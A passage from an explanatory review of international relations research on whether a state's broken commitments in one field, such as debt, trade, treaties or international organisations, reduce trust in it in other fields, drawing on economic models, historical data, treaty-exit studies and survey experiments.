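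Having a single reputation can also hurt a party. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, model a party that bargains with two others at once and may be the kind that never gives way. If it concedes to one, the other learns that it is flexible, so it cannot be tough with one and accommodating with the other. It never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and sometimes does worse. This reputation is for toughness rather than compliance, but it spreads for much the same reason as distrust does in Cole and Kehoe's model, because a party's conduct in every relationship depends on one hidden trait.

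### Three kinds of state

In Cole and Kehoe's model, a government either keeps all its contracts or breaks them all, which does not fit the uneven records that Downs and Jones describe. A single breach in the model also proves that a government is dishonest, because honest governments never break contracts, whereas in practice even reliable states occasionally break agreements. An example that allows for accidents, and for states that are unreliable in only one field, can accommodate both theories.

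Suppose every state is either reliable in both trade and arms control, unreliable in trade only, or unreliable in both. A state complies 95% of the time in a field where it is reliable and 50% of the time where it is not. Observers know these rates but not which kind of state they are dealing with. They think there is a 50% chance that it is reliable in both fields, a 30% chance that it is unreliable in trade only, and a 20% chance that it is unreliable in both. They therefore expect it to keep an arms control agreement 86% of the time.

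The state now breaks a trade agreement. Among 1,000 such states, 500 would be reliable in both fields, 300 unreliable in trade only and 200 unreliable in both. On average, 25 of the first group, 150 of the second and 100 of the third would break a trade agreement. Of these 275 violators, 100 are unreliable in both fields, so the chance that this state is unreliable in both has risen from 20% to about 36%. Observers now expect it to comply with arms control about 79% of the time instead of 86%.

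Suppose instead that observers had started with a 48% chance that the state was unreliable in trade only and a 2% chance that it was unreliable in both areas. The same breach raises the chance that it is unreliable in both to only 3.6%, and expected compliance with arms control falls from 94.1% to about 93.4%. The table also shows two extreme cases, in which observers rule out one of the unreliable kinds.

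| Chance that the state is unreliable in trade only | Chance that it is unreliable in both | Expected trade compliance, before and after the breach | Expected arms control compliance, before and after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 72.5%, 54.1% | 72.5%, 54.1% |
| 30% | 20% | 72.5%, 54.1% | 86.0%, 78.6% |
| 48% | 2% | 72.5%, 54.1% | 94.1%, 93.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 72.5%, 54.1% | 95.0%, 95.0% |

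The breach lowers trust in trade by the same amount in every row, but the drop in trust in arms control ranges from zero to that same amount. When observers think that a state is either reliable in everything or unreliable in everything, its reputation is general, as in Cole and Kehoe's main model. When they think that a state that breaks trade agreements is almost certainly unreliable only in trade, its reputation is segmented, much as Downs and Jones describe.

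Repeated breaches in trade damage trust in arms control only a little more than a single breach does. With the 30% and 20% estimates, even a long series would lower expected compliance no further than 77%. The breaches would convince observers that the state was unreliable in trade, but wouldn't help them tell whether it was also unreliable elsewhere.

Observers learn much more about a state's compliance with arms control from its conduct in that area than from its conduct in trade. If they began with the same estimates but had seen the state keep five arms control agreements before it broke the trade agreement, the breach would lower expected compliance with arms control from 94.6% to 94.0%. Without that record, expected compliance would fall from 86% to 79%. A general reputation can therefore become segmented as a state acquires a record, as in Downs and Jones's example of the teenager,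 even though observers reason in the same way throughout.

The two theories therefore disagree about what observers think causes breaches. A government that is impatient, or that doesn't feel bound by the agreements it signs, will be unreliable in many fields, but one that cannot resist pressure from its steel industry may be unreliable only in trade. A shock that affects several fields at once can also make a state temporarily unreliable in them.

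Because compliance varies between fields, governments have reason to think that many states are unreliable in only one. A breach in one field therefore gives them less reason to distrust a state in others. Their judgment may also depend on why the state broke its commitment. If the United States left its fishing treaty with Canada because the fish had moved, Japan would have little reason to doubt its defence pact with the United States. It would have much more reason if the president had said that no treaty should bind the United States once it became expensive.

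## Do debt defaults and seizures of foreign property affect trust in other areas?

Debt is the best-documented case of how a record of broken promises affects later cooperation, because foreign investors have lent to governments for centuries. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) used archives in nine countries to study three centuries of dealings between governments and foreign lenders. He concluded that lenders judged governments by their past conduct and seldom tried to punish those that defaulted.

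### What lenders inferred from default

Eberhardt (2021) explains in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* that lenders in Tomz's theory sort governments into three types. "Stalwarts" always repay, "fair-weathers" repay in good times, and "lemons" default in bad times and occasionally in good ones. Lenders revise their opinion of a government when it acts unexpectedly, much as observers do in Guzman's threshold model. A default during a boom therefore damages a government's reputation more than one during a severe slump.

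*Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (Tomz and Wright, 2013) reports some of the book's main figures. Of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece borrowed while still in default, and it needed guarantees from England, France and Russia. Among 30 governments with foreign debts in 1872, those with good records paid interest of around 5.5%, while past defaulters paid more than 8%. A significant gap remained after Tomz allowed for differences in debt and export earnings.

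Lenders seem to have charged defaulters higher rates because they expected further losses, not to punish them. If the rates had been a punishment, lenders would have earned more from risky governments than the risk justified. Tomz and Wright cite a study of returns from 1850 to 1983 that found no such excess.

Researchers disagree about how often creditors used force or sanctions. Tomz found that creditor governments generally did not even threaten force on behalf of bondholders. But Eberhardt cites research that put a defaulter's chance of extreme sanctions between 1870 and 1914 at about one in three. In Eberhardt's own data on up to 114 developing countries from 1970 to 2015, measures of reputation predicted default better than measures of the threat of punishment.

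The evidence so far concerns reputation within lending. There is less on whether lenders also considered a government's conduct in other areas, but interest rates in 1872 hint that a good reputation elsewhere generally did not make up for having no record of repayment. First-time borrowers paid more than 8%, as defaulters did, although they had never broken a promise to bondholders. If lenders had put much weight on how governments kept other agreements, they could have offered better terms to newcomers that had kept theirs. They may have done so for a few, since the figure is an average.

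Adopting the gold standard was a commitment in monetary policy, an area close to government debt. A study of ten countries between 1870 and 1914 found that those that had adopted it paid 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less on their debts, and concluded that adoption reassured lenders. Later researchers found no effect once they allowed for monetary and budget policies. Tomz and Wright suggest that the original result may have come from the type of bonds that risky governments sold. These governments typically sold bonds below face value and could repay them early at face value, so the bonds' prices tended to rise over time and their yields to fall. If risky governments also tended to adopt the gold standard, their yields would have fallen afterwards whatever lenders thought of the decision.

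### Trade and investment after a default

Trade declines when a government defaults on debts to other governments. If creditors were imposing sanctions, trade with creditor countries should fall most, but Tomz and Wright cite research finding that trade with other countries fell more. This makes it less likely that creditors were using trade to punish the default, but it doesn't show that trading partners lost trust. Defaults often accompany recessions, which reduce trade anyway. A defaulter's importers and exporters may also struggle to get credit, although commercial credit shrinks too briefly after a default to explain the whole drop in trade.

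Foreign direct investment, in which a company owns and runs a business abroad, also declines. Eberhardt cites a study finding that such investment from creditor countries fell significantly after a default. The companies may have concluded that the defaulting government would not respect their property either, or their own governments may have discouraged them from investing.

### Why defaults and seizures should coincide

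In Cole and Kehoe's model, a government that breaks one contract loses everyone's trust, so it has nothing more to lose by breaking the others. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, tested this prediction on defaults and expropriations, meaning seizures of foreign investors' property. They call the future benefits of honouring contracts "prizes". If the prizes are narrow, a default damages only the government's relations with lenders, and a seizure damages only its relations with direct investors. If they are broad, either act damages both relationships.

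For example, suppose good relations with both groups are worth $12 billion to a government, and it could gain $9 billion by defaulting and $4 billion by seizing foreign companies. If it honours only one kind of contract, it keeps $6 billion of the $12 billion when prizes are narrow, but only $2 billion when they are broad. The table shows what it would have in each case, in billions of dollars.

| The government's choice | Narrow prizes | Broad prizes |
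|---|---|---|
| Honour both | 12 | 12 |
| Default only | 15 | 11 |
| Seize companies only | 10 | 6 |
| Default and seize companies | 13 | 13 |

The government does best to default but leave the companies alone if the prizes are narrow, and to default and seize the companies if the prizes are broad, because sparing them after a default would save it only $2 billion. In Tomz and Wright's own simulations with broad prizes, defaults and seizures almost always coincided.

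### What governments actually did

Tomz and Wright recorded defaults and seizures from 1929 to 2004. They counted a default when a national government missed a payment to private foreign creditors or made them accept worse terms. Their definition of seizure included nationalisations, forced sales, takeovers of management and forced changes to contracts. They used records of US direct investment to decide which countries had foreign property to seize.

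Defaults were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, while seizures of foreign property peaked in the 1970s, with smaller surges in the 1960s and at the end of the period. Tomz and Wright think this difference in timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that good behavior brings broad rewards. Yet a count of the countries they list shows that countries that did one tended to do the other at some point.

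| | Never seized foreign property | Seized foreign property |
|---|---|---|
| **Never defaulted** | 53 | 14 |
| **Defaulted** | 35 | 60 |

Of the 95 countries that defaulted, 63% also seized foreign property, compared with 21% of the 67 that never defaulted. An association this strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But it need not reflect a lasting difference in how governments regard their promises. Many of the countries that did neither are rich, and others, such as Estonia and Slovakia, had less time to do either because they had been independent for little more than a decade by 2004.

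World Bank economists Eden, Kraay and Qian reached similar conclusions in *Sovereign defaults and expropriations* (2012), which used data on developing countries since the 1970s. They found that defaults and seizures tended to occur in the same countries in the long run but were uncorrelated in the short run. They also found little evidence that a recent default made seizures more likely, or that a recent seizure made default more likely. Defaults typically followed rapid borrowing and came when growth was low and economic policy weak. Seizures had no systematic relationship with growth, the quality of policy or the amount of foreign direct investment. They were less common under right-wing governments, and countries that seized property tended to do so again.

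Defaults and seizures therefore seem to have different immediate causes, as Downs and Jones would expect. Tomz and Wright suggest that a government is most tempted to default in a recession, because it owes a fixed amount on its debt even when money is scarcest. A government that is not very averse to risk would be most tempted to seize a foreign-owned mine or factory in a boom, when profits are highest. Tomz and Wright also note that direct investment made up a larger share of developing countries' foreign liabilities in the 1970s, before lending grew. This may explain some of the alternation, although Eden and colleagues found no link between the amount of investment in a country and seizures.

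Differences in timing between defaults and seizures are not enough to defend the extreme theory. If a default in a recession had already destroyed all trust, the government would have no reputation left to protect by sparing foreign companies. Defaults should then often have led to seizures, if reputation were the main protection for foreign property. A government might still spare the companies for practical reasons, since a seized factory may be worth little without the former owner's managers and parts.

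The evidence is compatible with a milder spillover. If a default made direct investors only somewhat more cautious, the government would still have much trust to lose, so it could reasonably default without seizing anything. The long-run association also gives investors some reason for caution. Someone planning a mine that will operate for forty years may want to know whether the country tends to seize property, even if a default does not mean that a seizure is imminent.

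### Seizures and credit ratings

Credit ratings are more direct evidence of beliefs about a government than records of what it did, because agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) publish their judgments of how likely it is to repay. Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo (2025), in *Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world*, examined ratings of up to 59 developing countries from 1996 to 2016. They converted the agencies' letter grades to a scale from 0 to 16 and compared ratings in the year after a seizure with those in other years. They allowed for fixed differences between countries, events that affected all countries in a given year, and economic conditions such as growth, inflation and financial reserves.

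After a seizure, S&P's rating was lower by 0.48 points (about 11%) and Moody's by 0.39 points (about 9%). That is a little less than half a step on the scale. The effect lasted two years at S&P and one at Moody's.

Biglaiser and colleagues argue that seizing property is a deliberate breach of international rules, whereas a government may default because it has run out of money. To test whether the manner of the breach matters, they used investors' claims against governments under investment treaties. In a direct expropriation, the government takes legal title or physically seizes the property. In an indirect one, it deprives the owner of nearly all the investment's value without doing either, for instance through taxes or regulation. Each claim of direct expropriation was associated with a rating about 12% to 13% lower. Claims of indirect expropriation had no statistically significant effect,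 though they may still have had one.

The difference makes sense if raters care about what a breach shows about a government's attitude to contracts. A new environmental rule may ruin a foreign company without showing anything about that attitude, but taking the company outright is harder to excuse. The agencies also connect property and debt in their published methods. S&P includes expropriation among the risks it considers, and Moody's has written that seizures under a weak rule of law may make default more likely.

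Some of the fall in ratings may have nothing to do with trust. Biglaiser and colleagues estimate that 8% to 11% of the effect arises because seizures reduce foreign direct investment, which leaves a government less able to repay. Seizures can also be expensive. Moody's attributed Belize's 2012 default to liabilities from the government's takeover of two utility companies. A rating agency that expected such costs could downgrade a government it considered honest.

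They attribute a larger part, between 29% and 32%, to a decline in the country's score on a rule-of-law index. This looks more like a change in reputation, but expropriation is one of the index's inputs, so a seizure would lower the score to some extent even if nobody drew any wider conclusion from it.

Poor ratings also make it harder for governments to borrow and make them more likely to seize property. To separate this from the effect of seizures on ratings, Biglaiser and colleagues used the number of seizures by other countries in the same region. Seizures nearby make a country more likely to seize property but should not affect its rating in any other way. They still found that seizures lowered ratings. However, the method fails if a regional slump or political shift both encourages seizures and worries the rating agencies, and Biglaiser and colleagues say they cannot establish causation.

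Their result also conflicts with a 2015 finding by the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen that expropriation reduced the interest governments paid on long-term bonds, apparently because it brought them money to service their debts. Wellhausen used a broader definition of expropriation that included tax and regulatory changes, and looked at effects over one to six months. Biglaiser and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain the disagreement. Both findings could be right if a seizure improves a government's finances at first and damages its prospects later. But the lower interest rates are a reason to doubt that lenders as a whole distrusted these governments, because bondholders, unlike rating agencies, risk their own money.

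Even if it were well established that seizures of foreign property affect a state's credit, this would be weak evidence about arms control. Bondholders and direct investors both depend on a government's willingness to respect foreigners' property, and the same bank or fund may hold both kinds of asset. Lenders therefore have good reason to fear a government that takes over foreign oilfields, but someone negotiating missile limits with that government has much less reason to, because respect for property is not what keeps a government to such limits.

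### Environmental treaties and foreign assets

Environmental treaties are further from finance, so they offer a better test of whether trust spreads between unlike fields. In Rose and Spiegel's model, lenders see a government that has joined many of these treaties as more patient. Suppose a treaty costs $9 million now and brings a single benefit of $12 million one year later. A government that values $1 next year at 90 cents today will join, because the benefit is worth $10.8 million to it. A government that values it at 60 cents will stay out, because the benefit is worth only $7.2 million.

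Lenders can learn about a country's patience in this way only if its treaties require more than it would have done anyway, and Barrett warned that some treaties may not. Rose and Spiegel gave every treaty equal weight, which they acknowledge is crude.

They used an International Monetary Fund survey of foreign-held financial assets, averaged over 2001 to 2003, and a database of up to 464 environmental treaties. Their main calculation covered 6,354 pairs of investing and recipient countries and allowed for distance, national income, population, shared language and several other influences. They entered two treaty counts separately: the recipient's total, which stands for its reputation, and the number it shared with the investing country, which stands for a creditor's ability to retaliate.

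Both numbers mattered, but Rose and Spiegel appear to have understated how much. They predict the natural logarithm of asset holdings, so a coefficient of 0.032 means that each additional shared treaty raises holdings by about 3%, not the 0.03% they report.

| Change in treaties | Rise in holdings reported by Rose and Spiegel | Rise implied by their coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One more shared treaty | 0.03% | 3% |
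| From 7 to 54 shared treaties | 1.5% | To about 4.5 times as much |
| 50 more treaties joined by the recipient | 0.65% | To about 1.9 times as much |

The larger figures are not very reliable either. The lowest value in the data is the logarithm of $100, which suggests that Rose and Spiegel entered $100 for pairs of countries with no recorded holdings. A change from nothing to $1 million would then count as a ten-thousandfold increase. The coefficients may therefore depend heavily on whether one country holds any of the other's assets, and on the arbitrary choice of $100.

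A common cause could also produce the association. Countries with capable governments and close ties to other countries may sign more treaties and attract more investment even if investors ignore the treaties. Rose and Spiegel recognise that both kinds of conduct involve a sacrifice now for a benefit later. To allow for this, and for the possibility that investment leads countries to sign treaties, they predicted treaty membership from how democratic a country was and an index of environmental sustainability. The estimated effects grew larger. But democracies may attract foreign investors for other reasons, such as better courts, in which case the method does not remove the problem.

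The results also differ on whether reputation or the fear of retaliation matters more. When Rose and Spiegel accounted for differences between world regions in this calculation, the recipient's total number of treaties still mattered, but the number of shared treaties no longer had a clear effect. For foreign direct investment, they found that shared treaties went with more investment, and that the recipient's total made no clear difference once they accounted for shared treaties. Direct investors apparently gained no confidence from treaties the recipient had signed only with other countries, although those treaties should be just as good a sign of patience.

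Formal withdrawals from environmental treaties were rare in the data. Nearly a hundred countries had never left one, the United States had left three, and the United Kingdom had left ten, the most of any country. Rose and Spiegel left open whether a country that breaks an environmental agreement suffers for it in other areas.

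## Do states that leave treaties find fewer partners in other areas?

In *Damaged Relations* (2023), Averell Schmidt found that after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members join fewer treaties with it, sometimes in other issue areas too. States outside the treaty join about as many with it as before.

All the cases are unilateral exits, in which one state withdraws from a multilateral treaty that continues to bind the others. This excludes the joint dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in 1991 and the withdrawals from GATT by states moving to the WTO.

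### Measuring cooperation after an exit

The conference version of the paper covers 2,579 multilateral treaties in the United Nations' public register from 1945 to 2010. States ratified them 74,255 times and left them unilaterally 572 times. One departure often prompts others, and members who expect more departures may change their behaviour in advance. Schmidt therefore focused on 222 exits in which a state was the first to leave its treaty.

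Schmidt measured cooperation by counting, for each year, the treaties a state ratified that the exiting state had already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's score towards the United States that year was four. Since the exiting state is already in these treaties, a fall in the score reflects other states' decisions to stay out. But the measure is indirect, because a government that stays out of an 80-member treaty to avoid one member also gives up cooperation with the other 79.

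Schmidt then compared the other members of the abandoned treaty with states that had never belonged to it. Schmidt illustrates the method with an invented example of seven states and three treaties. State C belongs to all three treaties and leaves one, while A and B remain in it. D, E, F and G are not in that treaty.

| | Treaties joined with C before the exit (average) | Treaties joined with C after the exit (average) | Change |
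|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow members (A and B) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Non-members (D, E, F and G) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both groups join fewer treaties with C than before, perhaps because there are fewer new treaties to join. But the fellow members' average falls by half a treaty more, and that extra half is the estimated effect of the exit. This difference-in-differences design works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the exit. In the real data, Schmidt therefore matched each fellow member with up to five non-members that had joined treaties with the exiting state at a similar rate over the previous four years and resembled the member in trade, power and level of democracy.

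Over the seven years beginning with the exit, fellow members' ratifications fell by 7.9% relative to those of non-members. Schmidt's summary of the published article gives the figure as 7% to 8%. The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. A typical treaty has about 25 members, who would normally make a total of 368 such ratifications in seven years, so the departing state loses about 29 of them.

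Relations might already have been worsening before the exit, which would make the exit a result of the decline rather than its cause. To check, Schmidt repeated the calculation as if each exit had happened one to five years earlier, and found no consistent fall before the real date.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simpler regression without matching, which Schmidt offers as confirmation, gives a fall of only 2% to 3%. In that regression, exits before about 1980 had no clear effect. The effect in the matched comparison was also strongest in later years, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

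### Effects in other issue areas

Schmidt expected the strongest reactions to exits that hurt the other members directly. When a state leaves a trade or security agreement, its partners may lose markets or protection at once. The harm from leaving an environmental treaty is spread over many countries and years, and leaving a human rights treaty mostly affects the state's own people. Schmidt therefore put economic and security treaties in one group and human rights and environmental treaties in another.

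After a state left an economic or security treaty, fellow members joined fewer treaties of these types with it, and also fewer human rights and environmental treaties. After a state left a human rights or environmental treaty, fellow members likewise joined fewer treaties of those types with it, but the effect on economic and security treaties was weaker and may have begun before the exit. Schmidt plots these cross-area effects without stating their size, and believes they are the first statistical evidence of their kind.

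If these results hold up, they are evidence against the view that reputations in different issue areas are completely separate. But they provide almost no evidence on whether conduct in trade affects arms control, because Schmidt put trade and security in the same group. If a state left a trade treaty and its partners then refused to join an arms control treaty with it, the analysis would record a reaction within the group.

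Exits from security treaties also contribute very little to the result, since they make up only nine of the 222 initial exits, compared with 121 from economic treaties. The security category covers narcotics, terrorism and policing as well as weapons, and the human rights category includes labour conventions.

Many treaties also belong to both groups. Of the 129 exits from economic or security treaties, 52 were from treaties that the UN had also tagged as dealing with human rights or the environment. An apparent spillover from one of these exits may be a response within the same field. When Schmidt removed the overlapping treaties, the cross-area effects shrank, although leaving an economic or security treaty still reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment.

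### Damaged relations or lost reputation?

Schmidt does not think reputation explains these results. Treaty exits are public, so if they revealed that a state was unreliable, every government could draw the same conclusion. Yet only fellow members reacted. In Schmidt's "experiential" theory, members react because the exiting state has renounced an obligation to them in particular. They also suffer the material harm and often have to defend the treaty in public, which draws them further into the dispute. For example, Iran's president said the US exit from the 2015 nuclear deal had destroyed mutual trust, while Japan and Australia, which were not parties, expressed only regret or concern.

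Exits that attracted more attention had larger effects, as the theory predicts. Fellow members reacted more strongly when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when it was the charter of an international organisation. Exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had no clear effect. This helps to answer the objection that non-members may not have heard about the exit, because that explanation implies the gap between members and non-members should be widest for small, obscure treaties.

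However, the main comparison cannot detect a loss of reputation that affects everyone equally. If members and non-members both joined 5% fewer treaties with the exiting state, the difference between them would be zero. The case against a general loss of trust therefore depends on a separate before-and-after comparison of non-members alone, which Schmidt advises treating with caution because it has no comparison group. Non-members' ratifications did not fall, and the margin of error allows for a drop of about 1% at most, unless some other trend was pushing ratifications up. After exits by major powers, non-members appear to have ratified slightly fewer treaties.

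Most treaties allow members to leave if they give notice, and only two of the 222 exits violated the treaty's terms. The United Kingdom gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China left the International Rice Commission without the required six months' notice. The data do not cover states that stay in a treaty and cheat. Schmidt acknowledges that leaving openly may even signal respect for the rules. A lawful exit tells outsiders little about whether a state keeps its agreements, so a theory of reputation for compliance could also predict that non-members would not react. They might react differently to a state that secretly violated an arms treaty.

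Fellow members may also have learned something that is useful only to them. If a state abandons a fisheries treaty with its neighbours, it may care little about those neighbours, which would make them wary of it without giving a distant country reason to be. Guzman raised the possibility that reputations differ between pairs of countries. Schmidt's results are compatible with that kind of reputation, which would carry over from one issue area to another within the same pair.

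A count of ratifications also doesn't show whether other states distrust the exiting state, are angry at it, or are deliberately punishing it. Schmidt expects exits that directly harm other states to have wider effects, partly because the injured states are more willing to retaliate, so some of the effect may be punishment in one area for conduct in another. The response does not seem to be directed only at the leader who decided to leave, since the effect was about the same whether or not the exiting state changed leaders within six years.

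### France and NATO in 1966

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was leaving NATO's military arrangements, though not the alliance itself. The allies had to move the headquarters from Paris to Brussels and withdraw their forces from France. The US defence secretary estimated the cost to the United States at $175 million to $275 million. Schmidt uses the case to examine how officials react when a state leaves, and treats it as a hard test because the exit surprised nobody. De Gaulle had talked of leaving since 1958, and the allies had begun to prepare in 1965.

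President Lyndon Johnson wanted no retaliation, and the State Department told US missions by telegram that "attempts at reprisals should be avoided no matter what the temptation". But his officials were angry. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether the order for American troops to leave included the dead in military cemeteries. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, had urged civility before the announcement but called for retribution afterwards. US officials pressed West Germany to take a hard line on the French troops stationed there, and to demand transit and overflight rights in France for the other allies. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard agreed, and compared de Gaulle's breach of solemn agreements to Hitler's conduct at the time of the Munich crisis.

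Before 1966, NATO members and other states followed similar trends in joining treaties with France. After that, the NATO members joined relatively fewer. The gap closed by 1972, which was unusual among the exits Schmidt studied. De Gaulle had resigned in 1969, and many allies had believed they could wait for him to go.

The evidence that outsiders were indifferent is weak. Schmidt found 46 articles mentioning France and NATO in *The Japan Times* in March and April 1966, but none reported a comment by a Japanese official. Japan depended on the United States for its defence, so its officials may have had reasons to keep quiet whatever they thought of France. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France, but the Soviet Union stood to gain from dividing NATO however reliable France was.

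The effects outside security do not look much like distrust either. Washington used France's isolation within the European Economic Community to push through a round of GATT tariff cuts, and Britain used it to revive its application to join the Community. Neither move required believing that France had become less likely to keep its trade agreements. Even the dispute over troops in Germany was partly ordinary bargaining about military access. The records show that allies who felt betrayed wanted to punish France, but not that they reassessed French promises in other fields.

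### Leaving international organisations

In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2025) found that leaving an international organisation is associated with worse ratings of political risk and lower investor confidence. Countries that leave are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. They attribute this to reputation. A government joins an organisation partly to limit its own future choices, so leaving makes others doubt that it will keep its other commitments.

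Damaged relations between governments cannot easily explain why market analysts would judge a country less favourably after an exit, since the analysts were not the ones betrayed. They might instead expect the exit to harm the economy, regardless of what it shows about the government's reliability. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that leaving economic organisations has limited material consequences on average, which makes this explanation less likely, though analysts may still have expected worse.

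A country's exit and its loss of cooperation may also have a common cause. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the same researchers report that countries tend to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members and their power is declining. Such a country might lose votes and treaty partners even if it stayed.

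The brief also describes withdrawal as more often a bargaining tactic than a final break. In about half of the 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, the country later returned to the same organisation. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs, and cancelled its departure. Governments that recognise an exit as a negotiating move have less reason to think the country is unreliable in general, though they may still resent the move.

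Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, also found that after a state leaves a treaty, members reform that treaty faster but reform similar treaties with comparable memberships more slowly, and the slowdown outweighs the speedup. Schmidt again attributes the slowdown to damaged relations between the state that left and the other members.

### The US withdrawals of January 2026

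On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, counts only six of them as formal intergovernmental organisations, although the United States had never before left more than two in a year. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means no longer taking part in or funding them, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026). The most important item on the list was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which later climate agreements are based.

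Other governments responded largely as Schmidt's theory would predict for fellow members, by criticising the exit and reaffirming their own commitment. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called it "regrettable and unfortunate", according to EUobserver's *Brussels rebukes Trump administration over quitting global climate organisations* (2026), and a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU would continue to uphold its international commitments. In June China's environment minister told a meeting in Brussels, organised by China, the EU and Canada, that the absence of some countries would not slow climate cooperation, the Thai news site RYT9 reported.

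These statements were about the climate and do not show whether the speakers now trusted the United States less on trade or defence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to addressing compliance when he reminded Washington that its dues to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets remained a legal obligation (Mishra, 2026, *UN's 'responsibility to deliver' will not waver*).

US allies show signs of wider caution. A Carnegie Endowment paper on multilateralism under Trump describes them as diversifying their diplomatic ties to protect themselves against an unpredictable United States. But they had other reasons to do so. EUobserver noted that Europe and the United States were already in dispute over US military action in Venezuela and threats against Greenland when Trump announced the withdrawals. No government is reported to have turned down a trade or security agreement because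 the United States had left the climate convention.

Schmidt found that leaving an environmental treaty had little effect on economic and security cooperation, but that exits by major powers and from large treaties provoked stronger reactions. It will be difficult to find out which finding matters more here. Almost every country belongs to the climate convention, so there are hardly any non-members for comparison. The United States has also continued to leave other bodies, including a European anti-corruption panel in September (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026). Schmidt stopped at 2010 because states can take years to register treaties with the UN, so a similar count of ratifications after the 2026 withdrawals will not be possible for some time.

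## What do survey experiments show about distrust crossing issue areas?

Survey experiments measure beliefs about other states directly, which counts of treaties cannot do. A researcher describes a state's past conduct, varies one detail between groups of respondents, and asks how likely the state is to keep a new agreement. Because respondents are assigned to groups at random, a large difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to that detail. The drawback is that respondents are usually members of the public reacting to an invented event.

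### A broken promise about prisoners

For a study published in 2019, Kim surveyed 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans in October and November 2016 about an imaginary South Korean treaty breach. Respondents read that South Korea had promised the United States in a security treaty not to mistreat prisoners of war. Most then read that an independent monitor had found that South Korea broke this promise in its handling of captured North Korean special forces. In the scenario, the two governments were then considering a new agreement on prisoners of war, the protection of historical artifacts in wartime, or South Korean tariffs on American goods. A comparison group read that South Korea had kept the prisoner treaty, and was asked only about the artifacts agreement.

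Americans rated how likely South Korea was to keep the new agreement (a first-order belief). South Koreans rated how likely Americans would think South Korea was to keep it (a second-order belief). The table combines the differences Kim reports, in percentage points, with the comparison group in each country set at zero.

| South Korea's record on prisoners | New agreement | Americans' expectation of compliance | What South Koreans thought Americans would expect |
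|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its promise | Artifacts | 0 | 0 |
| Broke its promise | Prisoners | −28.0 | −18.5 |
| Broke its promise | Artifacts | −23.3 | −12.6 |
| Broke its promise | Tariffs | −13.3 | No significant difference from artifacts |

After a breach, Americans were 4.7 points more confident about artifacts than about prisoners, and 10.0 points more confident about tariffs than about artifacts. Kim concludes that distrust spreads less when the new agreement is more remote from the broken one. But the 23.3 points are already a spillover, since a promise not to torture prisoners is quite different from a promise not to destroy monuments. Most of the distrust carried over between these two agreements, which are both part of the laws of war.

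### The missing comparison group

The effect on trust over trade is harder to estimate because Kim asked nobody about tariffs after describing a kept promise. If Americans would otherwise have trusted South Korea equally on artifacts and tariffs, the breach lowered their confidence on tariffs by about 13 points, a little under half the loss on prisoners. If they would have trusted it 10 points more on tariffs than on artifacts, the loss on tariffs was 23 points, the same as on artifacts. If they would have trusted it 13 points less on tariffs, distrust did not spread to trade.

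Kim recognised this problem and asked respondents to explain their answers. Americans who had read about the more distant agreements tended to say that the issues were separate, rather than that one agreement was easier to keep than another. This partly supports Kim's reading, though people don't always explain their own judgments accurately.

The South Korean results have the same gap. South Koreans thought Americans would be 5.9 points more confident about artifacts than about prisoners, but the difference between artifacts and tariffs was 1.7 points and not statistically significant. One respondent wrote, "We already lost their trust." Kim infers that South Koreans wrongly expected American distrust to spread evenly across issue areas. They may instead have thought Americans were suspicious of them on trade to begin with. The South Korean survey started eight days after the election of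 Donald Trump, who had complained during the campaign that the United States got "practically nothing" for protecting South Korea.

The results also don't show that South Koreans expected too much damage overall. At face value, they expected a loss of roughly 13 points on tariffs, about the same as the Americans' loss if baselines were equal, and they underestimated the damage on prisoners and artifacts. But Kim warns against comparing effect sizes across the two countries, because differences in translation and much else could affect them. Without that comparison, the results show only that South Koreans expected distrust to fade less with distance than it did among Americans.

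### Fear of lost trust as a reason to comply

If people exaggerate how far distrust will spread, their mistake could make their government more reliable. Suppose a government would gain $50 million by breaking a treaty on prisoners but lose $30 million because other states would then refuse it similar treaties. The breach would not affect its trade agreements. If voters wrongly believe that it would also lose $40 million in trade agreements, they will expect a net loss of $20 million. A government that depends on their votes may then keep the treaty.

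This depends on voters caring about their country's reputation and acting on that concern, which Kim did not measure. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) reports that the American public has a "taste" for reputation. But an experiment described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) found that Americans disapprove of leaders who back down from threats even when the leader is foreign, which concern for the United States' reputation can't explain. People may simply dislike leaders who go back on their word, in which case they might demand compliance whatever they believe about spillovers.

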